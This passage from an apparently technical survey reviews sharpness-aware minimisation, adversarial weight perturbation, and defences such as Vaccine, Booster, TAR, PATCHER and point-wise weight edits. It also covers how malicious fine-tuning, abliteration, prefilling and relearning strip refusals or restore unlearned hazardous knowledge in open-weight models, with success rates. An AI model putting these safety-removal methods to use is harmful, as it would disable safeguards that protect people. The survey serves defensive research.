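where L is the average loss on clean training data and the last term discourages large weights. SAM approximates the worst v with a single gradient step of length ρ:

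v = ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

It then computes the gradient at θ + v and uses that gradient to update θ. Like PGD training, it treats v as a constant when computing this gradient, although v depends on the weights. In an initial experiment, Foret and colleagues tried to account for this dependence, and the results got worse.

SAM needs two gradients per update, so the researchers trained the ordinary models for twice as many epochs. SAM still reduced the error of a wide residual network from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. These are errors on clean images, and the paper's experiments concern accuracy and mislabelled training data rather than attacks.

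### The claimed duality with adversarial training

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM should also make networks more robust to perturbed inputs. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Perturbing the input gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, while perturbing the weights gives (W + V)x = Wx + Vx. Either way, the later layers receive Wx plus a small error. If training makes them robust to the error Vx, they may also be robust to Wδ.

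This analogy doesn't prove that the two kinds of training are equivalent. In the earlier linear classifier, an input attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which training can reduce by shrinking the weights. A weight attack with a fixed budget lowers the margin by ε‖x‖₁, which training can't change because x is the data. In a deep network, x may be the output of an earlier layer, so training has some influence over that input.

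Zhang and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier with two kinds of feature. One feature matches the label with probability p and is too large for a small perturbation to reverse. The other n features are noisy, each with an average of only η times the label, so an attacker can easily reverse them. The robustness measure is the weight on the first feature divided by the total weight on the others. Ordinary training gives

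R = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2nη)

Adversarial training with an input budget ε multiplies R by η/(η − ε), while SAM with a small weight budget ε multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles R, but SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. The budgets apply to different quantities, inputs and weights, so equal values aren't equally strong attacks. The theory still predicts a much weaker effect from SAM when both budgets are small. The researchers acknowledge that the theory doesn't directly apply to deep networks.

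They did find a larger effect in their experiments. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the budget used in the AWP experiments.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
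| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The paper's headline result for CIFAR-100 is a rise from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% comes from training with the Adam optimiser, which is a weaker baseline than the ordinary stochastic gradient descent used in the table. The gain also depends on the network. In a comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points for the network in the table, but only 2.4 for a wider one and 2.9 for a vision transformer.

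The researchers suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. But adversarial training with a small budget may be a better compromise. On CIFAR-100, training with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255 gave 57.9% accuracy under attack, more than twice SAM's score. Its clean accuracy was 74.3%, which is 4.4 points below SAM and 2.2 points below ordinary training.

### Flatness does not guarantee robustness

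A network can have a flat loss landscape and still be easy to attack. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) conclude that flatness implies robustness only close to an input. They found that adversarial examples further from the input often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

Opazo (2026) argues in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that even their guarantee for nearby inputs has a flaw. The guarantee assumes that the loss on each example has zero slope once training has reached a minimum, but only the average slope has to be zero, because the slopes of individual examples can cancel out. Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the input 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input to 0.99 then raises the loss for label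 1 by 0.0023, over 210 times the rise that the guarantee allows. Nearly all of this rise comes from the neglected slope, which is about 0.23 (0.23 × 0.01 = 0.0023).

The same problem appeared in trained CIFAR-10 networks. Opazo perturbed the features entering the last layer, within a radius calculated from flatness alone to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.1. The loss rose by more than that in 24% of cases. Opazo's corrected bound includes the slope, but it covers only changes to these features. Applying it to pixels requires a limit on how fast the features change with the image.

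### Weight perturbation in text classifiers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tried these methods on BERT classifiers of film reviews and news articles. On long film reviews, adding AWP to PGD training on word embeddings raised accuracy under all six attacks they tried, by 1 to 9 points. It made little difference on short reviews, and on news articles it usually made the classifier slightly less robust. Combining AWP with FreeLB, the embedding method described earlier, gave gains that were more consistent across datasets but never exceeded 4 points.

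The paper's own method, MAWP, perturbs the embeddings and weights together over ten steps. It also adds up the weight shifts and, at the end, moves the weights in the opposite direction. This is in effect an extra training step, which AWP does not take because it only cancels its shift. Some of MAWP's gain may therefore come from that step rather than from robustness to weight changes. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. FreeLB++ is a stronger version of FreeLB.

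| Training | Short film reviews (SST-2) | News articles (AG News) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.8% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 13.3% | 28.2% | 15.8% |
| FreeLB with AWP | 14.8% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| MAWP | 31.3% | 31.4% | 36.0% |

MAWP clearly outperformed FreeLB with AWP on film reviews, but the two did about equally well on news articles. The gains were also large against only some attacks. Against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words, MAWP scored 15.9% on long reviews, compared with 13.5% for FreeLB with AWP. Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary training.

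SAM alone gave a smaller but broader improvement in the study by Zhang and colleagues. On a different set of film reviews, it reduced one word-substitution attack's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1% and another's from 84.1% to 74.5%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training on examples from either attack worked slightly better against that attack but much worse against the other. These models all classify text, so the results don't show whether weight perturbation would help a chat model resist jailbreaks.

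## Training language models to withstand malicious fine-tuning

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether with a short run of fine-tuning on harmful examples, without needing a jailbreak prompt. Customers of a fine-tuning service can do something similar by mixing a few harmful examples into the data they upload. Several groups have tried to prevent this by simulating the attack during safety training, much as adversarial training simulates attacks on inputs. The main difficulty is that the simulated attack is usually much smaller than a real one.

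### Why a small weight budget doesn't contain fine-tuning

Unlike PGD, a fine-tuning attack has no projection to keep the weights near their starting point. It repeats

θ ← θ − η∇L_h(θ)

The harmful loss L_h is the average negative log-probability of the harmful answers in the attacker's data, and η is the learning rate. The attacker chooses the number of steps, the number of examples and the learning rate after the developer has released the model.

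A rough calculation suggests that an attacker can leave a small region around the original weights in one step. AdamW, a common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size, so its first full step can move every weight by about the learning rate, η. For a model with 7 billion weights and η = 10⁻⁵, that step has an ℓ2 length of about 10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹), or 0.84. One of the defences below trains against changes of length 0.01. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch because the attacker's step isn't in the worst direction for the defence, but a real attack takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

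Training against small changes could still help if it slows the attacker. Suppose a model becomes harmful once one weight has moved by 1. With a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent takes 20 steps. If the defence reduces the slope to 0.05, the attack takes 200 steps, but the attacker can get back to 20 by raising the learning rate tenfold. AdamW may remove the delay without that increase, because it largely cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient.

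### Simulating a single step

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden activations, which they call harmful embedding drift. Their defence trains the model to keep refusing while its activations are perturbed. As Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a first pass computes the gradient g_l of the safety loss with respect to the activations at layer l. A second pass adds

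δ_l = ρ g_l / ‖g_l‖

to those activations, and training updates the weights to lower the loss despite the change. This closely resembles latent adversarial training with one attack step, but the aim is to resist later changes to the weights. The original experiments on Llama 2, OPT and Vicuna found that safety training became more robust while reasoning ability held up. A later version, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), perturbs only selected layers to save memory.

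Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate the attacker's weight update directly. If g is the gradient of the harmful loss, one step of length ε leads to

θ' = θ − εg/‖g‖

The training loss is the ordinary safety loss plus λ(L_h(θ) − L_h(θ')), which penalises the progress the attacker makes in that step. In practice, training adds λ(g − g') to the safety gradient, where g and g' are the harmful gradients at θ and θ'. For small ε the attacker's progress is about ε‖g‖, so the penalty favours weights where the harmful gradient is small.

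A small gradient doesn't always mean the model is safe. Let the harmful loss be w², with w = 3 and ε = 0.1. The simulated step lowers the loss from 9 to 8.41, a drop of 0.59. The drop equals 0.2w − 0.01, so training can reduce it by moving w towards 0, where the harmful loss is lowest because the model has already learned the harmful task. The safety loss has to prevent this.

Huang and colleagues report that Booster made fine-tuned models less harmful and preserved their performance on the customer's task. Both defences were designed for fine-tuning services, which are easier to defend than open-weight models because the provider runs the training and harmful examples may be a small part of the data.

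Akram and colleagues combined the two methods in one training step, which takes about four times as much computation as ordinary safety training. They then attacked Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning it for one epoch on 500 harmful examples. Before the attack, all the models had refused every test prompt. The moderation score comes from an OpenAI classifier, and lower is safer.

| Defence | Moderation score after attack | Refusals after attack |
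|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster | 0.401 | 50% |
| Both | 0.315 | 20% |

The researchers suggest that perturbing activations makes the content safer while simulating weight updates preserves refusals, but their evidence is thin. They used ten prompts, one run per setting and no undefended model, and when they repeated the combined defence, it kept 40% of refusals instead of 20%. They also set λ to 0.001, so Booster's penalty may have had little effect. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) chose 10 for Booster after a search.

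### A flat region around the unlearned weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to unlearning. Their objective is

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λℓ_r(θ)

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted material, and the retain loss ℓ_r preserves its other abilities. As in ordinary SAM, one gradient step of length ρ approximates the worst weight perturbation δ. To first order, this adds ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖ to the loss, so training favours weights near which the forgetting is hard to undo. The main experiments use ρ = 0.01.

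The researchers added SAM to three unlearning methods on Zephyr 7B. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a bad answer, gradient difference raises the loss on that text while lowering it on other text, and RMU, described earlier, redirects activations. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions before and after fine-tuning on some of the unlearned material. Guessing scores 25%.

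| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs | 60 examples, 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

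SAM clearly slowed relearning for the first two methods with little loss of general knowledge. But the protection weakened quickly, and 60 examples restored most of the lost knowledge in every model. RMU gained least. The researchers attribute its weakness to changing only three layers, while the attacker can train them all.

In some tests, random weight changes did nearly as well as SAM's worst-case changes. With NPO, random changes held the score to 35% after one epoch on 20 examples and matched SAM's 50% after one epoch on 40. SAM had a much clearer advantage after three epochs on 20 examples, with a score of 41% compared with 58% for random changes.

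Enlarging the region can also make the model lose knowledge it was supposed to keep. On a benchmark for making a model forget the Harry Potter books, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced verbatim recall after relearning from 58.4 to 53.0, but the score for that knowledge fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

It also isn't settled whether unlearning should aim for flatness. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, got their best results on image classifiers by making the loss on the forgotten data sharper. However, they measured how completely the data's influence was removed, not how well the model resisted relearning.

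### Many attack steps inside each training step

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate a longer attack. Their method, TAR, minimises

E[ L_TR(a(θ)) ] + λL_ret(θ)

Here a(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. When the aim is to preserve refusals, L_TR is a DPO loss that is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The retain loss L_ret combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for activations that differ from the original model's.

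One training step in the recipe for refusals works as follows:

1. Start a simulated attack from the current weights, with one of three learning rates.
2. Run 64 steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers.
3. After every fourth step, compute the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights.
4. Combine these gradients with that of the retain loss and use the result to update the original weights.

After each update, the simulated attack starts again from the new weights, so simulating long attacks takes a lot of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and that the model kept its harmless capabilities. Qi and colleagues re-evaluated these results and found that changing the random seed, the training software, the prompt format or the data could overturn them.

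### Continuing the attack

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue that this fragility is part of a wider problem. They reviewed fifteen defences and found that each assumed a limited attacker. Vaccine and SAM-based unlearning protect against small perturbations, while Booster and TAR train against a short simulated attack. Other defences scramble the activations behind harmful answers or try to make harmful training damage the model's general abilities. Nothing enforces these protections once the attacker has the weights, so the researchers predicted that longer training would weaken the defences.

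They tested six of the defences on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. The six were Vaccine, Booster, VAA, CTRAP, SDD and a version of SAM-based unlearning adapted to refusals. Each attack trained a LoRA adapter on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps), at one of three learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. A judge model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured capability.

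All 72 attacks on defended models made them more harmful than they were at release, by an average of 0.372. The smallest increase was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the same part of the first epoch as in the undefended model.

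Some defences made the attack costly even when they didn't stop it. The table gives four results at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable. VAA, which perturbs the weights and gives extra attention to the safety examples the model handles worst, did much better. On Qwen3, it left the attacker with a model that did little better than guessing on the capability questions. On Zephyr, it kept harmfulness low throughout, but the defended model was much less capable at release, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended one.

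Each run used a single random seed, and the researchers tested neither TAR nor the defences that scramble activations. They also used the same attack against every defence, so an attacker who adapted to a particular defence might do better.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

An attacker may not need to fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that a pretrained model already has a lot of harmful knowledge, so the attacker only has to disable its refusals. They tried prefilling and abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from the weights of one layer. Both methods take little compute and use no gradients.

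They tested TAR and SEAM. SEAM trains a model so that its gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions, so learning one makes the model worse at the other. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and AdvBench, along with each model's MMLU score before any attack.

| Model | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, prefilling | BeaverTails, abliteration | AdvBench, abliteration | MMLU |
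|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 20% | 85% | 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 96% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 62% | 47.4% |

Abliteration defeated SEAM almost as easily as it defeated the original model. TAR was more resistant but lost more than 20 points on MMLU, which doesn't fit the original claim that it preserves capabilities. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR themselves, with 4 to 16 simulated attack steps instead of 64, so their settings may partly explain the drop.

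In the abliteration figures, a request counts as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. When the researchers chose a single version in advance, the model defended with SEAM answered 58% of the BeaverTails requests, but the one defended with TAR answered only 6%, about the same as with no attack. TAR's results on a third set of requests, from HarmBench, are unclear because one table in the paper gives 33% for the full search and another gives 77%.

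Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training and raises the harmful loss of the edited model. They tested ART and other defences against both abliteration and a 20-epoch fine-tuning attack on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
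| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Booster reduced the success rate of malicious fine-tuning only to 71.8%. ART helped against the attack it simulates but not against fine-tuning, so training against one way of changing the weights didn't protect against another. ART can also make models refuse more harmless requests. On the small Gemma 3 1B, ART alone raised the share refused from 0% to 11%.

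### Simulating hundreds of steps

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* draws a different lesson from the failures, which is that the simulated attacks have been too short. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights as an attack vector δ. It then trains the original model on

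αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. The first term teaches the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe without one.

PATCHER saves computation by using the same δ for 1,000 training steps before running a new attack. Over 15 rounds, it takes 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 training steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for every training step would take 4.5 million. The whole process took 2.25 hours for a small model, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR.

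The researchers justify longer simulations with a bound on the relative error in the training gradient:

error ≤ η( M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train) ) + smaller terms

T_test and T_train are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G bounds the ratio of their gradients. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second term but does not change the first. With η = 10⁻⁵ and a real attack of 2,000 steps, the first term is 0.02M₋. The bound guarantees progress only when it is below 1, which requires M₋ to be less than 50. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent and the same harmful data in both attacks. It gives a reason to try longer simulations, but the evidence that they work comes from the experiments.

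The main test used full-parameter fine-tuning, which changes every weight, for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The researchers applied each defence to base models without safety training. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench.

| Defence | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 56.2% | 90.7% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 70.9% | 92.8% |
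| Booster | 57.4% | 52.0% | 88.4% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.4% | 80.8% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 33.1% | 56.4% |

PATCHER was the most robust on every model. Simulating only 50 steps gave little protection, and the gains levelled off after about 300. The researchers found no clear loss of utility. After fine-tuning on general instructions mixed with harmful examples, the Qwen 2.5 model scored 41.9% on MMLU with PATCHER and 35.7% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER also reduced the success rate of GCG prompts from 53.5% to 15%, although its training included no adversarial prompts.

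The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge model. Averaged over three sets of requests, PATCHER reduced attack success on Qwen 2.5 from 51.1% to 20.9% according to the main judge, Qwen3-Max. Four other judges scored the same attack, and their averages fell from 13.5–21.6% to 10.2–16.9%, a reduction of about a quarter, compared with 59% under Qwen3-Max. PATCHER still came first under every judge. The reduction was smaller under the other four mainly because they scored ordinary safety training as much safer than Qwen3-Max did.

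PATCHER's lead also shrank when the attack differed from the simulated one. The table gives the averages under the main judge.

| Attack on Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| A preference loss (DPO) | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Training away refusals first | 21.3% | 28.1% |
| LoRA, five times the learning rate | 67.5% | 61.0% |

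Fine-tuning on a different harmful dataset, ToxicDPO, had a similar effect. The AdvBench rates were 76.1% for ordinary safety training and 71.4% for PATCHER. The researchers suggest simulating a wider range of learning rates, optimisers and losses.

### Where the tests disagree

The results conflict most sharply on TAR. Kuo and colleagues found it the best existing defence against fine-tuning, while the PATCHER experiments found it much worse than ordinary safety training on both Qwen models. Kuo and colleagues trained it for 750 steps on a model that already refused harmful requests. The PATCHER comparison used 250 steps on models that didn't, which may have been too few to teach refusal. For Llama 3, the PATCHER researchers ran out of memory and used the model that TAR's developers had released. That model beat ordinary safety training on two of the three sets of requests, so the poor results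 on Qwen may be due more to the training than to the method.

Vaccine's results conflict too. It lowered the success of fine-tuning attacks by about 20 points in Kuo and colleagues' tests, but did worse than ordinary safety training under all five judges in the PATCHER experiments. The baselines differ: Kuo and colleagues compared Vaccine with a released chat model, while the PATCHER experiments compared it with a model trained on the same safety data. The choice of judge can also produce gaps this large, even within one paper. Kuo and colleagues report that abliteration of TAR succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests in one experiment and 83% in another, with a different judge and a somewhat different set-up.

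The papers also differ on whether a developer can keep up with attackers by simulating stronger attacks. PATCHER kept its lead when the attacker took more steps on a fixed set of examples, but the lead narrowed as the number of examples grew. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a developer can't win by training for longer, because the attacker moves second and can always choose a larger budget. Their attack used 45 times as many harmful examples as the main PATCHER test, and they didn't try it on PATCHER.

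## Small weight edits as a defence against adversarial prompts

Developers can also protect a model against attacks on its input by slightly changing its weights. In *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025) look for small edits to a finished model that stop jailbreak prompts from working. These edits are permanent and are themselves the defence, whereas adversarial weight perturbation shifts the weights only temporarily. The researchers also present their edits as a form of unlearning, since an edit that keeps a model from producing certain words could serve both purposes.

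### Three ways to choose the edit

The first method runs PGD on the weights to make refusals more likely. For a jailbreak prompt x, it solves

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log( Σ p_k(x; θ + δ) )

where p_k is the probability that the edited model gives to token k, and the sum covers tokens from refusal phrases such as "I cannot". If these tokens have a total probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and raising the total to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.51. The developer needs a list of refusal words but no examples of harmful answers.

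The second method sets the edit against an attacker who chooses the prompt:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of min over x of −log( Σ p_k(x; θ + δ) )

The sum now covers tokens associated with harmful compliance. The attacker looks for the prompt that makes these tokens most likely, and the developer looks for the weight edit that makes them unlikely even with that prompt. This is the objective of adversarial training with the signs reversed, except that the developer can't move the weights by more than ε. The attacker searches over mixtures of tokens instead of real prompts, as in the PGD attack by Geisler and colleagues.

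The third method, which the researchers call point-wise, works on a layer's output instead of the model's probabilities. The developer lists forbidden concepts, each represented by a vector cᵢ, and looks for the smallest change to a layer that keeps its output o away from all of them:

min ‖δ‖² subject to ‖o(x; θ + δ) − cᵢ‖ ≥ ε for every i

Here ε is the minimum distance between two vectors rather than a limit on the edit. The method applies to the feed-forward part of each chosen layer, which processes each token's vector separately.

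None of the three objectives includes a term for ordinary prompts, so only the small size of the edit protects the rest of the model's behaviour.

### The smallest edit to one linear layer

The third problem has an exact solution for a single concept c and a linear layer. Let h be the layer's input vector and W its weight matrix, so the output is Wh and differs from the concept by r = Wh − c. If the length of r is at least ε, the layer needs no edit.

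If r is shorter, the quickest way to reach distance ε is to move the output directly away from c, by ε − ‖r‖ along r. Many weight changes D would produce this move. Since ‖Dh‖ can't exceed ‖D‖‖h‖, the size of D must be at least (ε − ‖r‖)/‖h‖. The matrix that achieves this minimum is

D = (ε − ‖r‖)/‖h‖² · (r/‖r‖) hᵀ

For example, let W leave its input unchanged, with h = (2, 1), c = (1.4, 0.2) and ε = 2. Then r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the output has to move 1 further in the same direction. Since ‖h‖² = 5, the first row of D is (0.24, 0.12) and the second is (0.32, 0.16). The output moves from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8), which is a distance of 2 from c.

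The edit also affects other inputs. An input h' moves by (h·h'/‖h‖²) times the same shift, so (1, 0) moves by 40% of it, while (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to h, doesn't move. Some inputs end up closer to the forbidden concept c. For example, (1.14, −0.14) was 0.43 from c before the edit and lands almost exactly on c afterwards. An attacker who found a prompt that produces this vector would defeat the edit. A real model may have no such prompt, but only a new attack on the edited model could test this.

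When there are several concepts, Rezkellah and Dakhmouche repeatedly correct for the nearest one until the output is far enough from all of them or the step limit is reached. One correction can undo another. In the example, a second concept at (3.2, 2.6) is 2 from the original output but only 1 from the edited one, and correcting for it moves the output straight back. The process never satisfies both constraints, although a sideways move would. Three points are unlikely to line up like this in a real layer, but the procedure is not guaranteed to succeed in general.

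Even a successful edit controls only the distance from the concept at the edited layer. Later layers might still produce the forbidden word.

### Results on three models

The researchers attacked three models with PGD prompts. They compared the point-wise edit with SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt, and with a reminder in the system prompt to behave responsibly. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. The reminder results use the best of three wordings for each model.

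| Model | No defence | Point-wise edit | SmoothLLM | Best reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.0% | 5.9% | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 22.0% | 2.5% | 8.2% | 12.8% |

The point-wise edit did best on every model, though the reminder did almost as well on Llama and needs no access to the weights. The tables omit the number of prompts and any measure of uncertainty. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche report that the other two methods were barely better than no defence, but the table they cite repeats the figures above, so it doesn't show how far behind those methods were.

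In these rates, an attack counts as successful only if the model produces an exact target word or sentence, so a harmful answer in different words would count as a failure. This favours a method designed to steer the model away from chosen concepts. The researchers also measured how often the defended models refused outright, which they consider a stronger test.

| Model | Point-wise edit | SmoothLLM | Reminder |
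|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 87.5% | 24.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2B | 97.4% | 10% | 36.9% |

The edit seems to have made Llama and Gemma refuse nearly every attack. The result on Mistral is much less reassuring. If both tables cover the same prompts, Mistral neither refused nor produced the target text in about two thirds of its answers. Those answers could have been harmless, incoherent, or harmful but worded differently.

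The evidence for unlearning is weaker. The researchers measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to each token of a text. The edit raised the perplexity of forbidden text in all six tests. The largest relative change was on Mistral, where perplexity rose from 8.6 to 13.7, which means the typical probability per token fell from about 11.6% to 7.3%. The smallest was on Gemma, where the probability fell from 6.0% to 5.5%. Even after the edit, the forbidden words were still likely enough for the models to produce them. The comparison also lacks a control on unrelated text, so an edit that made the model worse at predicting all text could give the same result.

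### An edit computed for a known attack

The formula for the edit contains h, which depends on the attack prompt. The paper reports that the point-wise method takes from 10 seconds per test case on Gemma to 20 on Llama, which suggests that the researchers computed a new edit for each attack. If so, a developer would have to recognise an attack before defending against it, and could then just have the model refuse to answer. It would be more useful to compute one edit from a set of known attacks and test it on new ones, but the paper doesn't describe such a test.

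The paper also does not describe a new search for attack prompts after the edit. The 0% on Llama therefore shows only that prompts found earlier stopped working, and an adaptive attack might still succeed. The comparison with SmoothLLM and the reminder is also uneven, because neither defence requires knowing the attack in advance.

The tables include no general capability benchmark and no test on harmless requests. This omission matters especially for the second dataset, a list of 100 forbidden words that includes "justice", "war" and "sentence", because a model that avoided these words would struggle with ordinary questions about law or history.

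There seem to be no independent tests of the method. A survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, repeats the refusal rates without retesting them. It also cites work by Patil, Hase and Bansal on ROME and MEMIT, two earlier methods that edit facts in feed-forward layers. They found that facts deleted with these methods could still be recovered from the model's hidden activations and by rephrasing questions. The same could be true of concepts suppressed by the point-wise edit.

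### Why the max–min method may have done worse

Max–min training is the standard approach for image classifiers, so its poor result here is unexpected. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche suggest that preparing for worst-case prompts may make the method more conservative, but they don't test this. The explanations below are also conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that the methods had different tasks. The point-wise method only has to change the model's response to a known prompt. The max–min method has the harder task of finding one edit that works against any prompt, and a test on known prompts doesn't measure how well it does that.

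The weight budget may also have been too small to make a finished language model robust. Adversarial training of an image classifier changes the weights freely over many passes through the data, and Mądry and colleagues found that robustness requires extra model capacity.

Another possible cause is that the attacker used mixtures of tokens, so the edit may have defended against inputs that nobody can type. The loss also has a weakness, because the developer can raise it without limit by making the listed harmful tokens extremely unlikely, even if the model still complies using different words.

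The result doesn't show that this kind of training fails on language models in general. CAT, the embedding method described earlier, also trains the weights against a PGD attacker, but without such a tight limit on weight changes, and it made chat models much more robust to GCG. A fairer comparison of the edits would test the max–min method with several weight budgets and evaluate both methods on prompts found after the edit.

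### Edits that apply to every prompt

Other researchers have tried permanent edits that don't depend on a particular attack prompt. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, estimate the refusal direction s from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then strengthen it in the weights:

W' = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s has length 1, α sets the strength of the edit and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The edit moves the output for an input h by α(w̄·h) along s. In the earlier example, w̄ is (0.5, 0.5), so the output for (2, 1) moves towards refusal, but the output for (−2, 1) moves away from it because w̄·h is negative. The method therefore relies on w̄·h being positive for most inputs.

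The table gives some of the results before and after the edit. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreak prompts, and the last column shows results on ordinary instructions.

| Model | WildJailbreak success | HarmBench success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8% → 1.8% | 5.9% → 5.3% | 68.0% → 67.6% | 99.6% → 99.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7% → 36.7% | 22.5% → 1.9% | 71.8% → 71.9% | 100% → 99.0% |
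| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 91.8% → 58.8% | 31.6% → 12.8% | 45.8% → 45.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |

The edit had little effect on general knowledge, though the smallest model refused noticeably more harmless requests. The larger Qwen model still complied with over a third of the WildJailbreak prompts. These prompts existed before the edit, so an attacker who adapted to the edit might succeed more often. Abu Shairah and colleagues say that the method isn't meant to be a defence on its own.

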